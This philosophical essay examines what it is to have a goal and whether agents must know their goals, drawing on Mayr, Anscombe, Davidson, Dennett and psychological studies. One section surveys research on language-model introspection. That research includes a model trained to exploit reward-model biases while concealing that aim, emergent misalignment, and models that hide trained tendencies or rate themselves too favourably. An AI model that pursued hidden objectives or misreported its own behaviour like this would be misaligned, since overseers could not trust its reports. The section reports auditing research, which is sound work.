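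Mayr agreed that negative feedback helps organisms reach their goals, but he thought it only made goal-seeking more precise. In his view, goal-seeking is characterised by a mechanism that starts it. The wanderer might therefore have a goal after all, since hunger starts its search and eating ends it. That depends on whether a rule for stopping counts as what Mayr called a blueprint of the goal. He didn't require the animal to have the goal in mind. Okasha explains that Mayr reserved the word "purposive" for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal, which Mayr thought was common in mammals and birds.

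Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes do have goals, such as the blink that protects the eye, while the knee jerk may be an irrelevant by-product of certain nerves, just as the sound of the heart is irrelevant to its work. This is a reasonable answer, but it means we can't tell which reflexes are programmed in Mayr's sense until we know what they are for.

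Findings in biology have since given a better reason to doubt the theory. Okasha points out that genes' activity often depends on triggers in the environment, so the genome is not a fixed store of instructions. He concludes that the genetic program is at best a metaphor.

### Missing goals and rival goals

Nagel's approach has trouble with behaviour that fails to reach its goal. When a salmon swims towards a stream that has dried up, the stream can't send it any signals, so feedback from the goal can't be what makes the journey goal-directed. Nor can the availability of alternative routes, because no route leads to the stream any more. An observer could point to other salmon that did get home, but this reply fails for the search for the elixir of life, which nobody has ever found. The statistical version of Russell's theory failed for the same reason.

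When a system fails to reach its goal, it is also hard to say what that goal is. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. We would say the cat is after a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with its being after a bird.

We can't define the cat's goal as whatever it would go for if that thing appeared. Suppose its owner would put down some salmon just as a mouse came out, and the cat would go for the salmon. The cat is still waiting for a mouse, although it wouldn't chase one. The definition would also give the cat goals it doesn't have. As Scheffler noted, the cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream.

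We could try to save the test by adding "unless something gets in the way". If that covers anything that would stop the cat from getting the mouse, the test amounts only to saying that the cat would get the mouse unless it didn't. Otherwise we would have to list every possible obstacle, and the list would never end. Tugby shows that philosophers have run into the same problems in trying to define fragility and other dispositions by what would happen if something were struck, heated or dissolved. He does not claim that every definition of this kind must fail.

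Knowing what a behaviour evolved to do may not settle what its goal is. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that a behaviour's goal and its biological function can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He said that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with artificial light can show. In his view, the movement's function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen varies with sunlight.

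Okasha corrects the biology but keeps the point. Light is the plankton's main cue, but the movement probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators or brings some other benefit associated with the light level. Hill and his colleagues could reply that the light is only a marker and that safety is the real goal. The facts about the plankton don't seem to settle which description is right. Okasha suspects that convention partly determines which effect in a chain counts as "the" goal, as it does with functions.

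### Wanting as the core case

In 1976, by contrast, Andrew Woodfield argued that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something. He thought we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like a want. On this view, a person looking for the elixir of life has a goal in the full sense, while the process that regulates the blood's water balance has one only if it comes from a bodily state sufficiently like a want.

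This account easily handles missing goals, because people can want things that don't exist. It also avoids backward causation, since the want comes before the action. It makes consciousness necessary only if wanting requires consciousness, and Russell had described wants that people don't know they have.

Nagel replied with the example of a tadpole turning into a frog. Woodfield's account would require some inner state of the tadpole, perhaps a complex part of its genetic material, to resemble a desire or a belief. Nagel saw no useful sense in which it does. Okasha thinks Nagel was right, because the growth of a body is not much like deliberately pursuing a goal. But Nagel assumes that the tadpole's development really is goal-directed. Someone sympathetic to Woodfield could say instead that we describe it that way because we are used to thinking about people, and Okasha allows that this more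 general idea may be defensible.

### What the cases have in common

Okasha doubts Nagel and Mayr's shared assumption that they already knew, apart from a few problem cases, which processes are goal-directed. Both tested their definitions against a traditional list of such processes, which includes embryo development, body temperature control, migration, writing an article and the operation of engines. These have little in common except that each reliably reaches an end point, so finding out how a salamander regrows a leg does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream.

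He argues that if the cases share something deeper, it must be inside the system, because behaviour alone does not determine the goal. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the end point and helps to cause the process. A system might compare this representation with its actual condition and then change that condition to match. Such a system still works by feedback, but its standard is internal. A salmon could compare the water around it with a stored trace of its home stream, even if the stream no longer existed. Likewise, a representation of a mouse would determine what the cat is waiting for.

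This proposal no longer defines goals by behaviour alone, but it still doesn't require consciousness, language or knowledge of one's own goal. A stored trace of a stream need not be conscious or verbal, and the salmon need not have any beliefs about what its goal is.

But the proposal may not cover the whole list. To include the tadpole, we would have to say that its genes represent the adult frog, which is more controversial than saying that a brain represents the world. If representation doesn't unite the cases, Okasha thinks we should conclude that they don't form a natural kind, a group that belongs together because of how the world is. Our reaction to them may be all that unites them. Psychologists have found that from an early age, people see purposes where there are none. A firefly's mating display and an immune system's production of cells may both strike us as the work of something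 with a conscious aim.

That conclusion would concern the broad sense of "goal-directed" and wouldn't show that every animal's goals are only an observer's interpretation. Okasha sees every reason to think that some animals act on inner representations, because people do, and animals have similar brains and share ancestry with us.

### Goals without minds

Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally contain representations. He suggests that being goal-directed is a real property of a system, a power to bring about a certain result flexibly and despite obstacles. A system can be directed at a result it never achieves, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this view, what the system would do in other circumstances is evidence of its goal but does not constitute it.

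This lets Tugby say that the cat has one definite goal even though no test of its behaviour is infallible. It is less clear what makes the cat's power a power to catch mice and not birds. Tugby treats such directedness as basic, so he does not explain it. He also acknowledges that his theory may not cover goals that are impossible to achieve. And if a power needs only a little flexibility to count as goal-directed, then most powers may count, including the marble's.

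Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), understand goals as attractors, which are states or patterns that a system tends towards from a range of starting conditions. The agent does not have to encode the goal explicitly. They recognise that this definition is not enough, because if every state in which a system ends up were its goal, nothing could fail and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

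They therefore add conditions on how the behaviour begins, continues and ends. The agent must start the behaviour in relation to the goal, and must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. When the behaviour stops, what happens next must depend on whether it succeeded. Someone who wants a ginger ale and finds none in the fridge tries the pantry, then a shop and a café. Once they have the drink, they stop searching and move on to something else. If every option fails, they give up or find another way to serve whatever larger goal the drink was for. The wanderer might meet the condition on stopping, but it has no other method to switch to.

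Barandiaran and Rama give two examples of missing goals. The first is a migrating bird whose breeding ground climate change has made uninhabitable. They say the bird is still drawn there because the attractor belongs to the way the bird and its environment interact. But the breeding ground still exists and is just no longer useful. The second example is a musician who still trains in the hope of playing at a famous concert hall that has been demolished. The hall can no longer contribute to the interaction, so whatever keeps the musician practising must be somewhere else, most obviously in a memory of the hall, which looks very much like a representation.

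## Knowing what one is trying to do, from 1957

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who are doing something intentionally know that they are doing it, and know this without observing themselves. A memory of a concert hall could keep a musician practising even if the musician had never realised what the practice was for, but on Anscombe's view that would not be enough for intentional action. If she was right, at least some goal-directed behaviour requires explicit self-knowledge.

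### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. A man who knocks a cup off a table because something startled him can explain what happened, but the fright was not his reason for doing it. If someone answers "for no particular reason", the question still applies and the action may still be intentional. The question does not apply if the person says "I did not know I was doing that".

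One action has many descriptions, and the agent may know only some of them. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. He is then intentionally sawing a plank, but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. Anscombe's claim covers only the descriptions under which an action is intentional, so it doesn't imply that people know everything about what they are doing.

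Her main example is a man pumping water into the tank of a house by moving his arm up and down. The water is poisoned and will kill the people inside. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he says he is filling the tank, and if we ask why he is filling the tank, he says he is poisoning the household. Each answer describes the same action in wider terms and gives his intention in doing what we asked about.

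Suppose instead that he knows about the poison but doesn't care, and is only doing his job. Anscombe did not accept this as the right kind of answer to "Why are you poisoning them?", so by her definition the poisoning is not intentional. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that he poisons them intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. If so, people do some things intentionally that are not among their goals, so a requirement for acting intentionally need not be a requirement for having a goal.

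Anscombe used the phrase "knowledge without observation" for the kind of knowledge people have of many of their own movements. Someone writing on a blackboard with closed eyes can say what they are writing, and needs to look only to check that the chalk is leaving marks. She also ruled out inference, so the writer does not use clues to work out what they are writing.

Anscombe illustrated how this differs from ordinary knowledge with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, whereas the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket. If the shopper's list says butter and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe called this kind of knowledge, which an agent has of his own action, practical knowledge. She saw that it raises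 a problem when things go wrong. Someone may direct a building project without seeing it while the workers ignore every order. The director then seems to "know" something false, and scholars disagree about whether Anscombe accepted that.

### The stalking cat

Anscombe expected agents to be able to say what they are doing, but she also thought animals could have intentions. Aucouturier (2021) quotes her as saying that they can have them "though lacking any distinct expression of intention". Her example was a cat stalking a bird. We describe the cat as stalking, and not merely as crouching and creeping, because it can see the bird, keeps its eye on it and will do certain things if it catches it.

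Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, goes further and argues that the cat has practical knowledge too. It stays out of the bird's line of sight because it is stalking the bird. He holds that an agent can act in the light of a fact only if it knows that fact, so the cat must know that it is stalking. The right side of the heart pumps blood into an artery in order to get it to the lungs, but not even partly because the heart knows anything.

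The argument is weakest where it moves from "because it is stalking" to "in the light of the fact that it is stalking". To choose its route, the cat needs to represent the bird, where the bird can see, and perhaps the outcome of catching it, but it doesn't obviously need to represent its own stalking. If Marcus means only that the cat's goal guides its choice of route, nearly everyone who credits cats with goals can agree with him. But that is a much weaker claim than that the cat has a belief about what its own goal is.

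Marcus thinks the real difference between people and animals is that people can judge which ends are worth pursuing. A person can decide to catch a mouse next week and do nothing about it until then. A cat's aim, he says, exists only in what the cat does, though he counts waiting and hiding as doing something. He allows that this may underrate some animals. Martin Gustafsson, whom he is answering, seems to reserve practical knowledge for creatures with language.

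### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson imagined a man who writes on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them, pressing hard to make ten copies, but doubts that the pressure will reach the last sheet. If it does, Davidson said, the man makes ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is doing so: "all he knows is that he is trying". Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, quotes a companion case of a man who writes a will to provide for his children and doubts until his death that it will work.

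The philosophers Gilbert Harman and David Velleman reply that in such cases the agent intends only to try. This keeps the rule that intention requires belief, but it implies that the man would have done exactly what he intended even if all ten copies came out blank, which seems wrong.

Michael Thompson replies that the man does know that he is making ten copies. He can be making ten copies even if he doesn't succeed, just as a woman can be crossing the road even if a car hits her halfway. This reply works well if the man can check the sheets and go over any faint ones again. It is less convincing if he has one chance and will never see the copies, because it is then unclear what he knows beyond the fact that he is trying. Intentions for the future are also difficult to explain this way, since a forgetful person may intend to post some bills on the way to work without believing that they will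 do it.

Stathopoulos suggests that Davidson's examples depend on a hidden argument. Making ten copies, in the sense Davidson needs, is like winning a race, because nobody is doing it unless they will succeed. So to know that he is making ten copies, the man would have to know that he will succeed. But surely people can act intentionally without knowing the future. Stathopoulos thinks we can resist this argument by denying that people do such things intentionally. A runner intentionally takes part in a race, and may win as a result. Alternatively, we could say that anyone who really is making ten copies intentionally does know that they will come out.

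He compares the doubtful copier to a lottery player, who does not win intentionally. But winning a lottery is pure luck. A fast runner who holds back and then overtakes a rival at the line seems to have won on purpose, no matter how unsure she was of winning. Davidson's example still works if pressing hard on paper is more like running a race than buying a lottery ticket.

Davidson himself accepted that agents know what they are doing under some description. Whichever reply is best, the man in his example knows that he wants ten copies and is unsure only whether he is producing them. The example is evidence against the claim that doing something intentionally requires knowing that one is doing it, but not against the claim that having a goal requires knowing what the goal is.

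### Intention as a kind of belief

Velleman and Kieran Setiya have both defended versions of Anscombe's condition by making belief part of intention. In 1989, Velleman argued that an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. Suppose you expect to go for a walk. Your desire to know what you are doing gives you a motive to go, because going makes your expectation true. Velleman later replaced this desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person.

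Michael Bratman objected that this theory turns too many expectations into motives. If I expect to mispronounce a word, then on this theory my wish to know what I am doing gives me a motive to mispronounce it. But I do not intend to mispronounce it and will try to get it right.

Setiya holds that an intention is a belief about what one is doing, or will do, that can guide and motivate the action. He also gave a strong counterexample to the simple version of this view. A man is recovering from paralysis, and his hand is under anaesthetic behind his back. He tries to clench his fist and succeeds, but he can't feel it and doesn't believe he is doing it. Setiya concludes that intending to do something makes a person more confident of doing it than they would otherwise be, though that confidence may fall short of belief.

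People form these beliefs without enough prior evidence, which raises the question of what entitles them to the beliefs. Paul Grice said that this would make a decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Setiya answers that knowing how to do something can exempt us from the usual demand for evidence. This is plausible for clenching a fist with a healthy hand, but harder to apply to plans that depend on other people.

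Neither theory makes phenomenal consciousness necessary for having a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the knowledge in question need not involve conscious belief. It also contrasts acting for a reason, which these philosophers want to explain, with the merely purposive behaviour of other animals.

### Having a goal, acting on it and answering for it

An agent might need to know its goal to have it at all, to act on it intentionally, or to be answerable for it. Being answerable means other people can fairly ask the agent to justify pursuing the goal. These claims need separate treatment, as the case of the man who visits his rich aunt for her money without realising it shows. On Anscombe's account, he visits her intentionally but isn't intentionally courting an inheritance. Yet his cousins may reasonably blame him for courting it, perhaps because he could have noticed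 his motive by being more honest with himself.

Anscombe, Velleman and Setiya do not need the claim that having a goal requires knowing it, and that claim is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of finding out what one wants. A belief that one has a goal is true only if the goal exists. If the goal existed before the belief, the agent had a goal without knowing it. To avoid this, the belief would have to help create the goal, roughly as expectations, on Velleman's account, help bring about the actions they concern. That may happen when someone makes a decision. But if it always happened, nobody could discover a goal they already had, as the nephew does if he catches himself losing interest in his aunt, or as Russell's jilted traveller does when he realises he wanted revenge.

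### Mistakes about reasons

Psychologists have found that people often give false explanations of what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we may have little or no direct access to the processes behind our judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it might have.

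Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their responses with shared theories about what would plausibly cause them. An onlooker who knows the same theories can therefore explain a response about as well as the person who gave it. Critics replied that several studies by Nisbett and his colleagues had used unsuitable statistical tests. The critics reanalysed one of these studies and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. People's access to their own reasons seems to vary from case to case, and the stockings study shows that it can fail badly.

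The choice-blindness experiment went further by changing the choice itself. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including swaps that people later claimed to have suspected, they detected no more than 26 per cent.

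People explained choices they had not made in about as much detail, and with about as much confidence, as choices they had made. Some praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which no experimental programme had taken up.

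Weak preferences may be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, a separate group had judged the two women equally attractive. But in a later version with jam and tea, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps even when choosing between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People in both experiments knew what they were trying to do. The shoppers were trying to pick the best stockings, and the others were trying to pick the more attractive face. The results therefore can't show whether someone can have a goal without knowing it. Cases like the nephew's would be better tests, as would the later experiments in which psychologists tried to use unnoticed cues to give people goals.

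The results also do not refute Anscombe's main claim. She distinguished an agent's reasons from the causes of what the agent does, and the position of the stockings was a cause. None of the shoppers was trying to choose whatever lay on the right. The swapped photographs show that people can fail to remember a choice, or to compare it with its result, but her claim is about what people know while they are choosing. The results do undermine any assumption that a sincere, fluent answer to "Why?" is true, so a defender of Anscombe can no longer use such answers alone as evidence that people have practical knowledge.

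This affects answerability most. If people are answerable for a choice only when they can give their real reason for it, they are answerable for fewer choices than they suppose. If they need only be willing to offer reasons and stand by them, the participants were answerable even for choices they had not made. It seems better to say that people are answerable when they can understand a challenge and change course because of it. For that, they must be able to understand the goal once someone points it out, but they need not have known it all along.

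### Inferring one's own goals

The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses such mistakes in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) to argue more generally that people learn their own beliefs, wants and decisions by interpreting themselves, with the same mental system they use to interpret others. That system has more evidence about oneself, including feelings, mental images and inner speech, but it has no direct access to the beliefs, wants and decisions themselves. It works so fast that its conclusions don't feel like inferences, which would explain why people who invent a reason can't tell that they are doing so.

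Other philosophers, such as Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, think that people can detect many of their current attitudes directly but use interpretation to explain where those attitudes came from. A shopper could then know directly that she wants the best pair and still be wrong about why the right-hand pair appealed to her. Carruthers answers that people also misreport current attitudes. For example, students who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often report afterwards that they half believe what they wrote. But writing the essay may have changed their minds, so this evidence is not decisive.

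If Carruthers is right, Anscombe was wrong to think that people know their intentions without anything like observation. Carruthers's view also makes it harder to hold that having a goal requires knowing it, because people who infer a goal from their own feelings and behaviour are usually inferring something that was already influencing both.

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (2015), Botelho, Nunes and colleagues describe a program they built that learns about its goals in roughly this way. It starts with no notion of having goals. It records its own actions and the states of its world, works out which conditions its behaviour tends to bring about, and describes those conditions as its goals. It can also explain what each action contributed to reaching them.

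Botelho and his colleagues hold that events have meaning for a system itself, and not just for an observer, only if the system sees itself as having goals and recognises how the events bear on them. They don't make this self-interpretation a condition of having goals. Following Dennett, they allow that we can describe a system in terms of goals that don't determine its behaviour. They add that a system could describe itself in the same way, so it might see itself as pursuing something while only following rules.

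Their condition seems too strong if it covers everything that can matter to an agent. Food matters to a hungry dog whether or not the dog thinks of itself as having goals. The condition is more plausible for concerns that an agent can reflect on, which include the meanings in their program. They call these meanings cold because the meanings consist of information without any felt quality, and they leave felt concerns to future work.

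### Language models that describe themselves

Language models, which are programs trained to continue text, allow a more direct test because researchers can train a tendency into a model and then ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models further on examples of risky choices that were never described as risky. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, when the researchers asked such a model how it chose between lotteries, it answered that it was risk-seeking. They had not trained it to describe itself.

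In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested for more precise knowledge. They fine-tuned two models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as a Macbeth who was buying a flat. Each person had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers later asked the models for the weights, their answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without this training, the original models' guesses scored 0.10 and -0.01. Training the models to report accurately on about half of the imaginary people raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

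The models could not have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. This is good evidence that training on behaviour can also produce accurate reports. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that Betley's result could have another explanation, since training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking. The training would then cause both the behaviour and the report, and the report would not depend on the model detecting anything about itself.

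Some later findings fit that explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers produced the risk-taking by adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, and the model still reported its tendency to take risks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a very small change to a model could produce accurate self-description. A single adjustment that pushes everything towards risk would affect both a model's choices and how it describes itself.

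If reports and behaviour merely share a cause, further training should be able to change one more than the other. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on correct answers. Across 15 versions, including some trained on computer code, harmful behaviour and self-rated harmfulness rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But in the trivia models, the correct answers lowered average harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, so the models rated themselves as almost harmless when their behaviour was still harmful.

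Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to training a goal into a model. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught a language model that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They trained it to exploit most of these biases while concealing that it was seeking high scores. The model also exploited biases it had read about but never practised exploiting, which suggests something more general than a collection of separate habits. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it.

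Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked a rebuilt version of this model 100 general questions about its behaviour, and it described only two of the 52 biases. They then attached an adapter, a small component they had trained by getting hundreds of other models to describe behaviours trained into them. With the adapter, the model described 16. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores.

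This looks like a system that pursues an aim without knowing it, but its silence is poor evidence of ignorance because the researchers had trained it to conceal the aim. Marks and colleagues could draw out some of what it concealed by having it write the user's side of the conversation instead of its own. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models trained to have various tendencies often described them when asked. After further training they rarely did, but they still behaved the same way. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did the reverse in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained a model to be open about objectives that its instructions told it to hide, and it carried them out about as often as before. These results show that whether a model reports an aim can vary separately from whether it pursues it, but not that a model can have an aim without containing any information about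 it.

An adapter's success also does not show that the model knew its own tendencies beforehand. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) applied the method to side effects of fine-tuning that developers may not have intended. They collected 213 fine-tuned models and trained adapters to report whether each model had become more or less willing to go along with harmful requests. The adapters also worked on models that were not used in training. The best design had a separate input for the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model's internal activity. This resembles an outside measurement of the model more than knowledge the model has of its own intentions.

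Without such help, models' descriptions of themselves can be very poor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that models are severely limited in describing a trained behaviour that appears only in response to a narrow trigger. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested behaviour that researchers had not specially trained into the models. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. Across nine sets of tests, the predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same question about AI systems in general gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves correlated more closely with a model's behaviour, at 0.35.

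Nisbett and Wilson had said much the same about people. They thought an onlooker could usually match a person's explanation of their own behaviour. The models' predictions were also biased in their own favour, with less harmful behaviour predicted when the question was about them than about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some of the predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning.

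## Dennett's account, from 1971

People and language models often predict their own behaviour no better than an onlooker could. Dennett based his account of goals on the onlooker's predictions rather than the agent's own reports. In his mature view, if we can reliably predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent that wants certain things, then it does want them, even if it isn't conscious, can't speak and doesn't know what it wants.

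### The chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts what the computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine types its reply, but far too many parts matter for anyone to do this in practice. We mostly take the physical stance when something goes wrong, as when we predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

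From the design stance, we ignore what the parts are made of and assume that each will do its job. A player who knew a chess computer's program could predict its move by following the program's instructions. We also take this stance when we expect a match to light if we strike it, or a shrub to grow thicker after heavy pruning. Such predictions fail if something breaks. The best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

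From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the program is well designed for winning, and so asks what the best move would be. The answer depends on the computer's goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and on its information, such as where the pieces are. If the player leaves a knight undefended, a computer with the goal of winning pieces will presumably take it. But if the computer would lose a rook a few moves after taking the knight, and the program looks that far ahead, the player should expect it not to take the knight. If its programmers had given it the goal of losing as quickly as possible, the player should expect it to give away its queen.

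We have to ascribe goals and beliefs together. A man's standing under a tree suggests he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. Dennett started from what a creature needs. If we landed on a planet whose inhabitants had evolved by natural selection, we could work out what would help them survive and reproduce, assume they wanted those things, and predict what they would do given what they could perceive. We already do this with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, even if we know nothing about how psychologists train mice.

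Dennett argued that even behaviourists, who tried to do without goals, relied on such predictions. Suppose a mouse learns to get food by taking four steps and pressing a bar with its nose, and we move the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose at the air. We expect it to take a fifth step. This is a good argument that the mouse has learned more than a series of movements, but it doesn't show that a representation of food guides the mouse. A mouse with a habit of walking until it reaches the bar, and then pressing, would also take the fifth step.

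Dennett did not think that ascribing goals was enough to explain behaviour. Saying that a creature does what is rational takes for granted its intelligence, which a theory of the mind is supposed to explain. He compared this to taking out a loan. A scientist may say that one part of the brain sends a message to another, but must eventually repay the loan by describing machinery that does the job without anyone inside to read the message.

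According to Dennett, we can predict the moves of the best chess computers by taking the intentional stance, which means ascribing beliefs and desires to them, whether or not they are conscious or self-conscious. Our predictions would be the same if we called these beliefs and desires "Intentional whatnots" instead. A player who refuses to take the stance has to accept losing to the computer. But Dennett did not yet claim that the computer really wanted to win. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who thinks that wanting requires experience could accept all this and still say that the computer merely behaves as if it wanted to win.

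### A pattern that is really there

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Such a thing has a particular belief if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, and he treated desires in much the same way. On this view, what a thing believes is an objective matter, but we can detect it only by taking the intentional stance.

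Dennett requires the stance to give us predictions that we did not already have. Without this requirement, it might seem to apply to everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. But Dennett argues that we already knew the lectern would stay put, and made up the belief and the desire to fit.

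The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. He imagined Martians who could predict everything we do by calculating how our particles will move. They would not need to treat us as having goals, any more than an engineer needs to treat a thermostat that way. If we have goals only for observers who find it useful to ascribe them, we would have none for the Martians.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in the world, however accurate their calculations. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialing a number to order 500 shares in General Motors. They could still fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

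He also imagined a contest in prediction between us and a Martian. A woman answers the phone, and from her side of the conversation we gather that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy a bottle of wine on the way. We predict that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian would have to calculate every turn of the car and every time it braked. Our prediction would also hold if many of the details changed. If the first shop were shut, for example, the husband would probably try another. His behaviour has the plasticity and persistence that Nagel described, so the intentional stance tends to work where behaviour is goal-directed in the broad sense.

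The pattern is not always complete. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well. Dennett thought that no further fact would make one of them right. This fits the suggestion that there may be no fact about whether a very simple animal wanted ham or cheese. His view is harder to accept about a person who could tell us which they wanted, but their answer would be more behaviour for an interpretation to explain.

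These arguments make a good case that the pattern is objective. But the Martian example doesn't settle whether the pattern is enough for having a goal, since someone who thinks wanting requires experience can agree that the Martians have missed a pattern.

### What it takes to be a person

Dennett had partly answered that objection five years earlier. He thought that attempts to say what a real belief needs, beyond its use in prediction, set the standard too high. Requiring believers to be able to put their beliefs into words, or to be conscious of having them, would rule out many human beliefs. In *Conditions of Personhood*, he argued that language and self-consciousness are conditions of being a person rather than of having beliefs.

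Dennett listed six conditions for being a person. A person must be rational, have states such as beliefs and desires, and be treated by others in a certain way. A person must also be able to treat others in that way, communicate in words, and be conscious in a special way that involves self-consciousness. He argued that the conditions build on one another in roughly this order.

Dennett treats being rational, having beliefs and desires, and being the object of a stance as aspects of being an intentional system, so they occur together. Having a goal requires nothing more. If we predict that a potted ivy will grow round a corner because it "wants" the light, and it grows that way, then the ivy is an intentional system of a very low grade. Dennett thought it wiser to say this than to look for a line above which such descriptions become objectively true.

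To treat others as having minds, a creature needs beliefs or desires about their beliefs or desires. Peter Ashley told Dennett that his dog had whimpered for the chair Ashley was sitting in, the only one she was allowed to sleep in. She then scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But Dennett pointed out that she may only have learned that scratching brings Ashley to the door. Dennett would have been more impressed if she had tried something new, such as running to the window and growling.

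Dennett had once thought that such second-order states needed language, but he changed his mind. One of his examples was a nesting bird that lures a predator away by pretending to have a broken wing. The behaviour is instinctive, but Dennett still counted the bird as a second-order system, because we explain why the behaviour evolved by its usefulness in giving predators a false belief. He did not require the bird to represent the outcome at all.

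Language comes later in Dennett's order because, on his view, meaning something by one's words already requires intentions. He followed the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker must intend the audience to respond in some way, and to respond partly because they recognise that intention. Suppose a man leaves out some china that his daughter has broken, so that his wife will see it. He has not told his wife anything, because his plan works even if she never realises that he left it there on purpose. If talking requires intentions about other people's thoughts, it cannot be what makes intentions possible.

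This argument is strong against anyone who thinks that language came before intentions, but weaker against Davidson, who held that belief and language depend on each other. Grice's account also fits badly with Anscombe's. People are rarely aware of such complicated intentions when they say they will be late for dinner, so on her view they do not act with those intentions. Dennett preferred to call the intentions unconscious.

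Self-consciousness comes last. Dennett agreed with Anscombe that people are responsible for an action only under a description they are aware of, since otherwise nobody could argue them out of it. He added the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons care which of their desires move them to act. A smoker, for instance, may want to stop acting on the desire for a cigarette. To bring about such a change, Dennett thought, people have to treat themselves as they would treat someone else, asking for reasons and offering arguments, threats or bribes. He thought this required a conscious dialogue with oneself, and therefore language.

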